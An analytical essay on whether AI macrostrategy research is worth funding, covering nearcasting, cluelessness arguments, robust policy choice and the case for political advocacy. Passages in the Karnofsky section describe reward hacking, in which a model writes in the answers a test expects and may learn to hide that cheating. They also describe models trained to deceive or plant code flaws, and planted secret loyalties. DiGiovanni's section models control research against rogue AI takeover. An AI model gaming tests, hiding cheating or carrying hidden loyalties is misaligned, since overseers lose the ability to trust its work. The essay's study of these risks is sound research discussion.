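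The tests show whether someone can keep working, but not whether their conclusions are true, so a person could complete all of Karnofsky's stages and be no closer to the truth. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* treats success in empirical research as only moderate evidence of good strategic judgement, because strategists get so little feedback.

### Nearcasting

Later in 2022, Karnofsky turned to nearcasting to make the questions more manageable. He adapted the name from "nowcasting", which means estimating who would win an election if it were held today. This is easier than predicting the eventual winner.

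The researcher begins by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one, for example because companies build it soon with roughly their current methods. The researcher then names an actor. Karnofsky used Magma, an imaginary company he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra. In his scenario, Magma has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within a year. It trains its AI by having people approve or disapprove of what it does across a wide range of tasks, but understands little of what goes on inside the AI. Magma can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying something similar and less safe in the meantime.

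Once the actor is fixed, a researcher can list its choices. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky went through ways Magma might try to align its system, and why each might or might not work. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) covered how and when to build and release powerful systems without knowing how safe they are or how close others are to having their own. It added an imaginary international agency, IAIA, and divided events into three phases, because the choices change as the technology does. In the first phase, Magma believes it is close to transformative AI, but the world cannot yet use powerful AI that is known to be safe.

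The researcher then asks which choices would help and what people could do today to make those choices easier. For example, if Magma would need outside inspectors, someone could start training them now. Finally, the researcher relaxes the assumptions and checks which conclusions still hold.

Under these assumptions, the researcher does not have to predict when transformative AI will arrive, who will build it, by what method, or how governments will have changed by then. Karnofsky also argued that a scenario with an early arrival deserves extra attention because people would have little time to think once it began.

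Even so, much remains open. Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* does not rank the main activities of Magma and IAIA, because the right order depends too much on the details. The difficulty of alignment is also unknown. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed very soon*, two forecasters, Eli and Charlotte, accepted the same scenario, but Eli put the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and Charlotte put it at 56 per cent.

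They differed even more about the value of further effort. Eli thought that doubling the work on reducing the risk would change it by 3 per cent of its level, and Charlotte thought 0.4 per cent. Since Eli put the risk at 75 per cent and Charlotte put it at 44 per cent, the change would be about 2.3 percentage points by Eli's estimates and less than 0.2 by Charlotte's. A funder who trusted Eli would value the same extra work about thirteen times as highly as one who trusted Charlotte, although both accept every assumption about Magma.

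The simplifications also have drawbacks. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that the world looks ordinary a year before transformative AI, so it must then change very quickly, and he said this was a key way in which reality would probably differ. Advice for one company facing one momentous decision may not suit a world in which many companies keep releasing slightly stronger systems. He preferred to start with the simple case and generalise from it because it is easier to picture.

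Karnofsky did not claim that nearcasting is very reliable. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, but he thought some broad features of the future are predictable even when details are not, just as people can forecast a warmer climate over decades but not rain a few weeks ahead. Researchers could also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their advice changes. He called this feedback less than good, and rightly, because advice that stays the same over several rounds may rest on the same mistake each time.

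### Whether nearer AI makes the questions easier

Another version of the argument, made in 2023, was that the field most lacked "holistic" macrostrategy, which combines separate estimates into one picture that can guide action. The estimates depend on one another. For example, a research project that needs fifteen years is a poor choice if AI will be decisive in ten, and the kind of system that arrives first affects how fast abilities grow, which affects whether human overseers can keep up. By this account, hundreds of people worked on alignment, but fewer than 20 were mainly trying to build such combined models.

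Proponents expected the best projects to be more than 100 times as effective as the typical one. Even moving someone from a typical project to one ten times as effective would achieve as much as recruiting nine more people to the typical project. But the factor of 100 was a guess, and the gain appears only if researchers can recognise the better project beforehand, which sceptics doubt.

In 2023, proponents who had once thought strategy questions mostly hopeless began to consider them much easier, because recent progress had made the arrival of advanced AI within five to ten years more plausible. Five to ten years is easier to forecast than twenty or more, and the likely developers and methods were becoming visible. This seems right, since a researcher who can see which companies lead has less need to reason about an imaginary company like Magma. But a shorter timeline also leaves less time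 to use the answers, so a question can become less worth studying even as it gets easier.

Some central estimates also remained unstable. One proponent first expected it to take a year or two to get from unremarkable AI systems to AI (or the people controlling it) running the world. After further thought, they changed this to a middle estimate of about three and a half years, with a 90 per cent range from six months to fifteen years. Plans for six months and for fifteen years would look very different, so a model that combines this estimate with several others may not narrow the choices much.

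### A place in the portfolio

Forethought's founders (Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar) made their case for the organisation in 2025. They thought that AI might do most AI research within about two to eight years, that progress in other technologies could then accelerate sharply, and that society was unprepared. They considered issues other than alignment especially neglected, including how to govern new weapons of mass destruction or an automated army, how to prevent dictatorship, and what rights to give digital beings. They also wanted to study what would make the future very good, because most earlier work aimed only at avoiding catastrophe.

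Flynn hoped that research would settle enough for policy work to begin, whereas Forethought mainly wants to find problems that others have missed and start work on them. In 2022 Karnofsky considered it more important to answer known questions than to look for new ones, and he observed that the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had discovered its main causes very early. Forethought can partly answer this objection, because most of the problems on its list were already known in outline and needed people to work on them more than they needed to be discovered.

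The group planned to grow slowly and hire from the handful of people with the best records on hard questions about AI's future. It would write mostly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government instead of working directly with policymakers. At launch, it had enough money from two wealthy donors to last until about March 2026, and it wanted another $1–2 million. The multiplier is attractive because these sums are small compared with the grants that such research might redirect. But the plan to grow slowly implies that money was not the main constraint. If only a handful of people can do the work well, doubling the field's budget would not double its useful output, and the field is neglected partly because the work is difficult.

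80,000 Hours recommends macrostrategy research to people who are well suited to it, though it concedes that jobs are scarce and conclusions are hard to check. It points out that this research helped widen the field beyond its early focus on misalignment, and that some people now work on preventing AI-assisted pandemics or measuring how much power AI takes away from people. Since nobody knows which dangers will turn out to be serious, 80,000 Hours thinks covering more of them is valuable.

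This reply partly avoids the problem of not knowing whether an intervention would help or harm. A funder can pay for better defences against pandemics without knowing whether a slowdown would help. But the reply is not enough to support the bottleneck argument, because every new topic takes researchers from an old one, and adding topics does not show which deserve the most people. The review's answer to the worry about influence is also modest. Researchers who never meet a minister can still reach grantmakers and founders of new organisations, whose priorities may eventually influence those in power.

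80,000 Hours argues against postponing speculative questions until there is better evidence or AI can help answer them. It says that neglected risks might arrive suddenly and that society should prepare with a portfolio rather than a single bet. The portfolio argument is a good reason to have some macrostrategists, particularly when there are only dozens, but it doesn't show how many there should be or that anyone else should stop and wait for them.

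## The view that the main questions cannot be settled now

The portfolio argument assumes that macrostrategists can find out something useful. Some critics doubt this, at least for now, and hiring more researchers would not address their doubt. Their reasons range from the philosophical claim that nobody can compare the total consequences of such far-reaching choices to the practical hope that the questions will be easier in a few years.

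### Cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, examines an old worry about judging actions by their consequences. Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an elderly woman across the road. They delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people conceive a child later that day. A few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived, so everything that child goes on to do depends partly on the decision to stop. These effects do not fade with time, and they do not neatly cancel out. If a million independent effects were each worth +1 or −1 at random, their total would on average be about 800 away from zero, far more than the value of helping one person across a road.

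Greaves does not think this threatens ordinary decisions. Stopping might lead to a better child or a worse one, but so might walking on, and there is no reason to think either outcome is more likely to follow from one choice than the other. The unforeseeable effects therefore do not change the difference in expected value between the two choices, and the helper can decide based on the effects she foresees.

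The harder cases have serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because survivors have children of their own and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and the effect could outweigh the benefit to the children saved. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that Greaves cannot separate these cases from the harmless ones, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes.

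The dispute over slowing AI has the same structure as the cases Greaves discusses, though none of those cases involve AI. The arguments for and against a delay differ too much in kind for anyone to assume that they balance.

One way to describe this predicament is to give up single probabilities, an approach Greaves explores without firmly endorsing. A person with "imprecise credences" holds a set of estimates, such as every figure from 30 to 70 per cent, because the evidence does not favour one over the others. This makes choosing difficult when one action is best on some of these figures and a rival is best on others. A liberal rule permits an action unless some rival beats it on every figure, so the person may choose either. A restrictive rule permits an action only if no rival beats it on any figure, which may leave no permissible action.

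Neither rule helps a funder choose. Greaves also thinks the liberal rule fails to account for a donor's unease, because it treats the donor like someone picking between two equally good options, which people do without unease. She allows that a simpler view may be correct. On that view, a rational person settles on a single best estimate and acts on it, and there is no special problem to solve.

### Unawareness and the sign of AI safety work

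Anthony DiGiovanni has extended this kind of argument to AI. He starts from "unawareness", meaning that people have not thought of many of the outcomes that matter and picture others too roughly to say how good they would be. For instance, the phrase "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI turns everything into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans one per cent of the reachable universe.

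DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone affected, however distant, a person needs grounds for expecting that an ideally informed version of themselves would rate its total consequences higher. Second, if their understanding of those consequences is coarse enough, they have no such grounds. Third, he says, their understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions. He concludes that concern for the impartial good favours no action over any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

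The worked case in DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-run future into four outcomes. Rogue AI settles space, relatively benevolent humans do, relatively malevolent humans do, or something else happens. In one set of estimates, control research makes the rogue outcome 2 percentage points less likely. Of these, 1 point goes to the benevolent outcome, 0.1 to the malevolent one and 0.9 to everything else. If the four outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 in that order, the research is worth

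−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

Lowering the value of the benevolent outcome from 2 to 0.2, and changing nothing else, makes the value of the research −0.0122. The research does harm in this case because, on these figures, rogue AI would use space better than benevolent humans would.

Another comparison keeps the values fixed and varies the research's effects. If the research lowers the probability of a rogue takeover by half a percentage point, its total effect is +0.0005. If it raises that probability by half a percentage point, perhaps because companies with control measures become complacent, and lowers the probability of the "something else" outcome by the same amount, its total effect is −0.0045.

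DiGiovanni says that these numbers are arbitrary, and that this supports his argument because nobody has good reason to narrow the ranges enough to determine the sign. But ranges that are wide enough will always include both signs, so the argument depends on whether they have to be that wide. He quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. So Greaves does not think that the problem she raised defeats the case for work on AI risk. DiGiovanni replies that she and MacAskill understate how often such work could backfire.

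DiGiovanni denies that unforeseen consequences cancel out here the way they did for the woman crossing the road. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems may realise that public sympathy for these systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to gain power. That discovery is some evidence about the considerations not yet discovered, but the campaigner cannot say how much. People also notice some possibilities more readily than others, and people inclined to act may mostly think of reasons to act.

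DiGiovanni's case seems strongest on the value of a future in which AI or humans have settled space. It is weaker on whether control research makes a takeover less likely, because researchers can test some control measures on existing systems. He accepts that people can trust their intuitive comparisons when they understand the mechanisms deeply and have consistently succeeded in similar situations. A government minister who wants to protect living citizens may not fully meet both conditions, but her aim is more modest than an impartial altruist's, and she does not have to compare civilisations in other galaxies. She still has to know whether her policy lowers the risk to those citizens, and complacent companies or an accelerated race could make her estimate wrong too.

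The EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, held a week of debate on the argument in August 2026 (*Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). The accompanying competition drew 76 essays. The judges, including DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not changed their minds much, and they withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000.

Elliott Thornley replied that a person can still rule out some actions that are not best on any estimate in the set, namely those that do worse than a random mixture of other actions on every estimate. A judge answered that being best on one estimate is weak support for the actions that remain. For example, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one estimate and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

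Magnus Vinding objected that, under DiGiovanni's rule, a single dissenting estimate makes two actions incomparable. If 99 of 100 estimates favoured an action, it would be strange to treat the case for it as no better than if only 50 did. He proposed degrees of preference instead. The idea is attractive, but a real person's set of estimates has no clear boundary, so nobody can count how many favour each action.

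### Keeping options open

A more practical reply is to favour actions that leave people free to choose later. Preventing extinction preserves the chance to correct mistakes and change course, whatever people come to value. A funder could therefore support this work without first estimating what the far future is worth. The same reasoning favours saving money, training officials, or passing a law that expires unless legislators renew it.

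DiGiovanni says that people who accept most of his argument but trust such cautious steps should take them, and should drop popular projects that depend on arbitrary guesses. But he is not convinced that they are safe. Someone who saves for later may inspire others to save too, which could leave an urgent project without funds. More thinking might also lead a person to an action that does some good but is not clearly better than what they would have done anyway.

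Keeping one person's options open can also close another's. A pause in development gives regulators more choices, but it may prevent a careful company from building a system first. Even so, these problems are easier to study than the value of the far future. For example, a funder can check whether its money is still available, and a lawyer can say how hard a law would be to repeal.

### Unreliable forecasts and the case for resilience

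Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask what could justify a figure such as a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of many similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The figure therefore rests on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgement as a number makes it look more rigorous than it is.

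A forecaster's good record on other questions does not solve this problem, because scores mostly reflect fairly common events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many rare disasters a 1 in 100 chance, and another gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance. Even if none of the disasters happened, an assessor would need about 300 independent cases to say with 95 per cent confidence that the first forecaster's figure was too high, and no such series of cases exists for extinction.

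People who hold this view also argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that an estimate nobody can check is a poor reason. They also worry that if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it could seem to justify almost any measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They prefer policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) builds on this to argue for resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm without predicting exactly what will go wrong. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, partly because one failure could then do more damage.

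They are right that a bare probability of extinction should not decide a policy. But the lack of evidence counts against confident low estimates as well as high ones. Choosing resilience is also a strategic judgement, even when made without a probability of extinction. It assumes that harms will usually be small enough to recover from, and that defenders will have time to learn. Someone who expects a single AI system to overcome every defence at once will not expect resilience to help much.

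### When a robust policy is the best choice

An example with invented payoffs shows what a decision maker has to believe before preferring a robust policy, meaning one that does fairly well in every possible world. Suppose that in world 1 only a few companies can build dangerous AI, while in world 2 many groups can. Policy A puts strict controls on the leading companies, and policy B spreads access widely so that more people can build defences. The robust policy funds better security, incident reporting and emergency planning. Regret is the gap between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available in the same world.

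| Policy | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| B | −8 | 10 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Robust | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Let p be the probability of world 1. On average, policy A is worth 18p − 8, policy B is worth 10 − 18p, and the robust policy is worth 3 + p. Policy A is best when p is above 11/17 (about 65 per cent), policy B is best when p is below 7/19 (about 37 per cent), and the robust policy is best in between. If the decision maker's estimate of p is in that middle range, research matters only if it could move the estimate outside it.

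If p starts at 50 per cent, the robust policy is worth 3.5. A study that is right 60 per cent of the time in either world would move p to 60 or 40 per cent, and the robust policy would still be the best choice. A study that is right 70 per cent of the time would move p to 70 or 30 per cent, and the decision maker would switch to A or B. Either would then be worth 4.6, a gain of 1.1.

Whether someone with imprecise credences gets an answer depends on how widely their estimates of p range. If the estimates run from 40 to 60 per cent, the robust policy beats A and B throughout, and even DiGiovanni's strict rule allows the comparison. If they run from 30 to 70 per cent, A is best at one end and B at the other, so no policy is best across the whole range. If doing nothing is worth 0 in both worlds, Thornley's argument still rules it out, because tossing a coin between A and B is worth 1 on average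 in either world. The decision maker could also choose the robust policy because its largest regret is only 7, but this adds a rule about how cautious to be, which the evidence about AI cannot supply.

The robust policy's payoffs also need defending. If its payoff were only 1 in each world, the band would shrink to a single point, with A better above 50 per cent and B better below. There might also be a third world, in which the robust policy reassures everyone just before a disaster and has a payoff of −20. To recommend resilience, a government needs some reason to think the policy's payoffs are more like 4 and 3. Strategy researchers can help by studying feasibility and scenarios. Parts of this work are fairly easy. For example, finding out whether a hospital can keep running during a cyberattack is much simpler than finding the probability of human extinction.

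### Waiting for events and better tools

Some questions may become easier if people wait. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that researchers will later have more information to predict the course of AI, and might have very sophisticated AI tools to help with the hardest reasoning.

AI systems have become good at short-term forecasting. In the Metaculus Cup tournament, entrants give probabilities for questions about current events. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won a cup in 2026. One tournament involves some luck, but the improvement makes AI forecasters hard to dismiss.

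It is less clear that this skill carries over to strategy. In a tournament, the organiser chooses the questions and the answers are known fairly soon, whereas a strategist has to decide which questions are worth asking. Many of those questions compare two courses of action, such as slowing AI and not slowing it. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Forecasters also rely on how often similar things have happened before, but DiGiovanni points out that the effects of advanced AI may depend on mechanisms quite unlike those behind the events that forecasters have predicted well.

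Strategy does include many smaller forecasts, though. A researcher studying a slowdown might want to know how many chips a country will import next year, or whether a licensing rule would survive a court challenge. An AI forecaster could make hundreds of these forecasts for little money and update them every week. But a forecasting tournament does not test the judgement needed to combine them into a recommendation.

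The essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* is more optimistic. Its author, who builds decision-analysis tools at the research group QURI, thinks developers could use existing methods to build software that gives strategic advice as good as a respected human analyst's. The most trusted analysts in AI safety rely largely on public information, which software can also use. The author can imagine near-term AI systems providing more trustworthy analysis of AI safety strategy than current researchers do, and suggests that this might be a relatively low bar.

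A common objection is that AI improves mainly at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. The essay responds that AI is also getting better at writing simple, maintainable code, which is harder to check. It also proposes tests of strategic skill. Developers could have a system predict what a particular expert would conclude after long deliberation, let it play strategy games such as *Civilization 5*, or score its forecasts. They could also check whether its arguments are consistent and its facts correct.

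None of these tests is very similar to deciding whether to slow AI. Predicting experts' conclusions is a good test only if the experts are right, and the veterans Muehlhauser consulted disagreed with one another. *Civilization* has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a losing player can start again. An argument can be consistent and accurate in every detail and still omit the most important consideration.

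DiGiovanni suggests a more informative experiment: testing forecasting methods in fields where new considerations have overturned accepted views at different rates, to see which methods still work as such reversals become more common. If AI forecasters kept their advantage in the fields with the most reversals, that would be better evidence of strategic skill than another tournament win. A comment under the QURI author's essay proposes recording the strategies that AI systems recommend today and having a more trusted AI grade them in ten years. This would give strategists some feedback, but too late for many of the decisions they care about.

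Timing is a problem for AI advisers generally. The essay's guess is that if transformative AI were five years away, it might take three of those years for AI advisers to become capable enough and for institutions to trust them. That would leave two years to use their best advice, although early versions would be useful before then. 80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon, because AI progress is so uneven across tasks. Better advice might also change less than hoped because, as the essay acknowledges, leaders often decide badly out of stubbornness or because of conflicts of interest, even when they have already been given the right advice.

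Some decisions will be due before the answers arrive. Funders must award this year's grants, and legislators must vote when a bill comes up. Suppose the decision maker in the example, starting at 50 per cent, could wait for the study that is right 70 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 4.6 if the choice is still open when the study arrives, and 0 if it isn't. The robust policy is worth 3.5 now, so waiting is better only if the chance of losing the choice is below 1 − 3.5/4.6, or about 24 per cent. If waiting would bring perfect knowledge, worth 10, the limit rises to 65 per cent.

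A government can often avoid this choice by adopting the robust policy now and switching to A or B when better evidence arrives. This works if the first policy is easy to reverse and A and B are ready to use. Strict controls on AI companies need trained inspectors and a way to find large computing clusters, which may take years to set up. A government that delays these preparations may learn that policy A is right but be unable to carry it out.

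## The view that enough is known to act

Some people think too much time has already been spent waiting for better answers. In their view, strategy research was necessary when the field lacked basic concepts and had few practical projects, but most people would now do more good in well-defined work. Holden Karnofsky makes this case mostly for technical work and jobs at AI companies, while Jason Green-Lowe makes it for political advocacy.

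### Karnofsky's ready projects

In 2022 Karnofsky urged more people to try the field's open strategy questions. By July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he was advising most people who wanted to help to look for an ordinary job. He had in mind what he calls "well-scoped object-level work", in which each project has a definite goal and the people doing it can find out whether they have reached it. The introduction to the interview, published that October, counts 39 such projects.

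One of them is to reduce "reward hacking", which happens when an AI system passes the test for a task without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write an app might write in the answers that the test expects. A simple remedy is to tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, and to tell it the opposite once people are using it. Training then does less to reinforce cheating against instructions. Researchers can count how often the model cheats before and after. Karnofsky conceded that the model might only have learned to hide its cheating. He thought the models of the time were unreliable enough for researchers to limit that possibility, but this becomes less reassuring as models improve.

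Other researchers train models to deceive people or plant flaws in code, then test ways of catching the models. Some of the work isn't technical. Companies have to decide when a model should refuse a customer's instructions and whether it may end a conversation. People outside the companies can stockpile good masks for a pandemic or track how many users fall in love with an AI.

Karnofsky's thoughts on security show how he chooses among such projects. Suppose that ten companies have similarly capable models. Protecting one company's model from theft achieves little, because a thief can steal from another. But if attackers plant secret loyalties in the models of seven companies, the world is much better off if the other three companies' models still work as intended. One company can therefore do some good by preventing sabotage even if the rest do nothing. This reasoning, itself a small piece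 of strategy research, had moved Karnofsky towards emphasizing sabotage more and theft less.

He remembers the period around 2016 very differently. AI systems were too weak for interesting experiments, so researchers mostly theorised about alignment, and other people raised awareness or recruited. At Open Philanthropy, he had little measurable output to judge anyone's work by. He later wrote a series of blog posts on why this might be the most important century in history, and ended it with a "call to vigilance" because he had no action to recommend. Since then, models have become capable enough to experiment on, and many organisations offer jobs with managers and clear tasks. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that there is probably a way to use whatever skills someone has.

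These changes explain why there is more to do, but they don't resolve the questions Karnofsky listed in 2022, such as how hard alignment will be. Someone can measure reward hacking without knowing how hard alignment will be, but a funder deciding how much to spend on such work and how much on a campaign to slow AI needs at least a rough idea.

Karnofsky also has a large financial interest in the subject. He had joined Anthropic that year, and his wife is its president and one of its founders. Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias legitimate and said people should weigh his arguments instead of trusting him. The conflict of interest matters most for his claim that a safety-minded company does good by staying at the frontier, and gives little reason to doubt that researchers can now run useful experiments.

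### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In a May 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that bad incentives are the central problem. A company that releases a dangerous model early keeps the profits and market share, while the public bears most of the harm. He thought researchers understood this well enough, but too few people were putting political pressure on governments to change it. At a minimum, he wanted companies to consult an outside party, such as an insurer, auditor or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

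His own meetings had convinced him that most politicians lacked basic information rather than advanced research. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a representative's district office asked him for materials explaining what a data centre is.

Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He classified people largely by job title, counting fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers' time between research and advocacy, and assigned support staff according to what their organisation did.

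He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mainly studies trends in AI capabilities, and the 10 at CAIP, because he expected CAIP to run out of money. He did not publish the names, since some organisations prefer a low profile, but he offered to consider sharing them with people who had good reason to see them.

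Green-Lowe thought this ratio was the wrong way round. He gave the example of a builder who has a year to put up as many houses as possible on 300 acres. With 1,000 workers, the builder should make one a full-time surveyor, but with only two he should not, because the one remaining carpenter could not put up enough houses to make use of a perfect grid. The benefit of support work grows with the number of people it supports, so he concluded that the supporting team should almost always be the smaller one.

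Green-Lowe then ranked jobs by their distance from the companies' incentives. Officials who make and enforce rules change the incentives directly. Advocates are one step away, people who draft laws are two, and people who comment on proposals are three. Researchers who classify risks or forecast the future, a group that includes most strategy researchers, are at least four steps away. Their work helps only if somebody takes each of the remaining steps. He wanted as many researchers as possible to become advocates, with perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field drafting laws and similar documents.

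A later essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (mid-2026), makes much the same case. Its author, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, wanted at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. The essay reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A commenter who had an AI model read the submissions found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised the loss of human control or similar concerns. Both figures suggest that these dangers get little attention, though the first makes the neglect look more extreme.

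### How far the staffing argument goes

Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on whom he counts as a researcher. Putting CAIP's ten staff back among the advocates lowers it only to about 3.1. But if a quarter of his researchers were policy analysts who spend most of their time drafting bills and briefing officials, counting them as advocates would leave about 152 researchers and 106 advocates, a ratio of 1.4. The quarter is hypothetical, but job titles aren't enough to rule it out. Green-Lowe himself made a smaller correction by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which left about 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

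The estimate is also a poor guide to whether there are too many strategy researchers. 80,000 Hours estimates that only dozens of people work full-time on AI macrostrategy, so most of Green-Lowe's 200 were probably studying particular policies, risks or trends. Someone could agree that the field has too many papers on how to classify AI evaluations and still want more work on whether slowing AI would help.

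His rule about support staff has exceptions too. An air force employs more mechanics and ground crew than pilots. A survey also helps only one building site, whereas any number of officials and donors can use a good study, including many he didn't count. More importantly, a surveyor sometimes finds that the land floods. That finding stops the carpenters from building in the wrong place, so it is worth having even if there are only two of them and it doesn't help them build faster. In 2017 Carrick Flynn had also compared people in policy to carpenters, but he thought they still lacked a foundation to build on.

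Green-Lowe describes the value of the field's work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. This is right but incomplete, because Q can be negative. If a policy's Q is −2, doubling P from 3 to 6 doubles the harm, from −6 to −12.

Green-Lowe considers the best policies clearly positive. CAIP estimated that its proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. Valuing a life at $1 million, Green-Lowe calculated that a 0.1 per cent chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion. On these figures, the rules would be worth their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by about one in a million. The cost of compliance therefore hardly matters. But a rule that raised the chance by one in a million would do an equal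 amount of harm, so the case for a rule depends almost entirely on whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

Green-Lowe replies to several fears that rules could backfire. He doubts that companies would leave the country, because they already pay very high costs to stay in places like Silicon Valley. He also doubts that audits would drive out smaller competitors, since a company that can spend $1 billion training a model can spend $1 million checking it. These replies are fairly convincing for audits, but less so for CAIP's most ambitious proposal, a licensing regime with emergency powers, because a government could use such powers in many ways.

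### Partisanship and durable mistakes

Advocacy can make an issue partisan. A commenter on the series argued that this had already happened in the United States, where advocates took their proposals to the Biden administration and its actions then created lasting opposition among Republicans. Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weak and would not necessarily last, but he agreed that it had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. He proposed insisting on sponsors from both parties, hiring staff from both, and giving advocates about four hours of training in how to avoid partisan language. This seems sensible, but it cannot stop a president from embracing or attacking their proposals.

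A poor law can also be hard to remove. One of Green-Lowe's former colleagues noted that Congress has fully repealed less than one law per two-year term on average. CAIP had chosen to focus on Congress partly because its decisions last, but that durability also makes a bad law more harmful. Lawmakers can limit the damage by including an expiry date, and CAIP's bill would have created an office to keep its technical thresholds up to date.

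Advocates also need proposals to promote. Green-Lowe believed that plenty of well-researched proposals already existed that nobody had taken to Congress. Karnofsky's experience with safety frameworks shows that a proposal can look ready when it isn't. He worked on early versions with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Some companies adopted frameworks that committed them, or seemed to commit them, to pausing alone if they could not make a model safe. Karnofsky now thinks such a pause would often achieve little if competitors carried on, and that people had not fully thought this through. He still credits the frameworks with making companies spend more on safety and shaping later regulation.

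The CeSIA essay accepts that advocates need some kinds of research, including studies of which arguments persuade officials, work that turns a law's general duties into specific requirements for companies, and research that might show that the essay's own recommendations do harm. To show what political will could achieve, the author cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 per cent to 7 per cent. Greenblatt later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent. The author considers the direction of the change more important than the numbers, but both come from strategy research.

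One commenter doubted that today's best practices would be enough. The essay's author replied that people can find out by applying them, since safety tests and incident reports also show when current methods are failing. This is one of the better arguments for acting early, because acting can supply the evidence that strategists lack. But it applies only to measures that produce such evidence.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

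CAIP closed in 2025, after about two years and more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. The immediate cause was lack of money. A former employee who wrote about the closure conceded that nobody really knew how much CAIP had achieved, because it was mainly building relationships for later use.

The employee blamed both CAIP's own failings and the way funders treat advocacy. CAIP had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong roles. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. People familiar with the funders said these problems were the main reason funders were reluctant. But the employee also thought funders set too high a standard for advocacy because they feared that a clumsy group would make AI safety partisan or use up politicians' limited time. Funders employed far more academic researchers than experts in advocacy, and American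 tax rules discourage gifts to organisations that mainly lobby. The employee roughly estimated that direct advocacy received less than 3 per cent of AI safety spending.

A commenter suspected that some leading donors' financial ties to AI companies had played a part. The former employee thought this unlikely and suggested that some funders have more faith in the companies. The closure is weak evidence about advocacy in general, because it involved one organisation and had several plausible causes. Green-Lowe also had a personal stake in his argument, since he was trying to raise money for CAIP when he made it.

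### Choosing among ready projects

People who agree that enough is known to act can still give a newcomer opposite advice. Green-Lowe wanted researchers to go to Washington, while Karnofsky thought slightly too many people were already working on federal policy. Karnofsky expected any large change in political will to come from new evidence or an incident rather than from people saying more. He also thought that if Anthropic had campaigned for licensing, it would have lost credibility without getting a law passed. This doesn't prove that CAIP was wrong to propose a licensing law, because a lobby group can take positions that a company cannot.

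Political conditions have also changed since then. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Karnofsky's view of federal policy might be out of date, and somebody has to keep checking such judgements.

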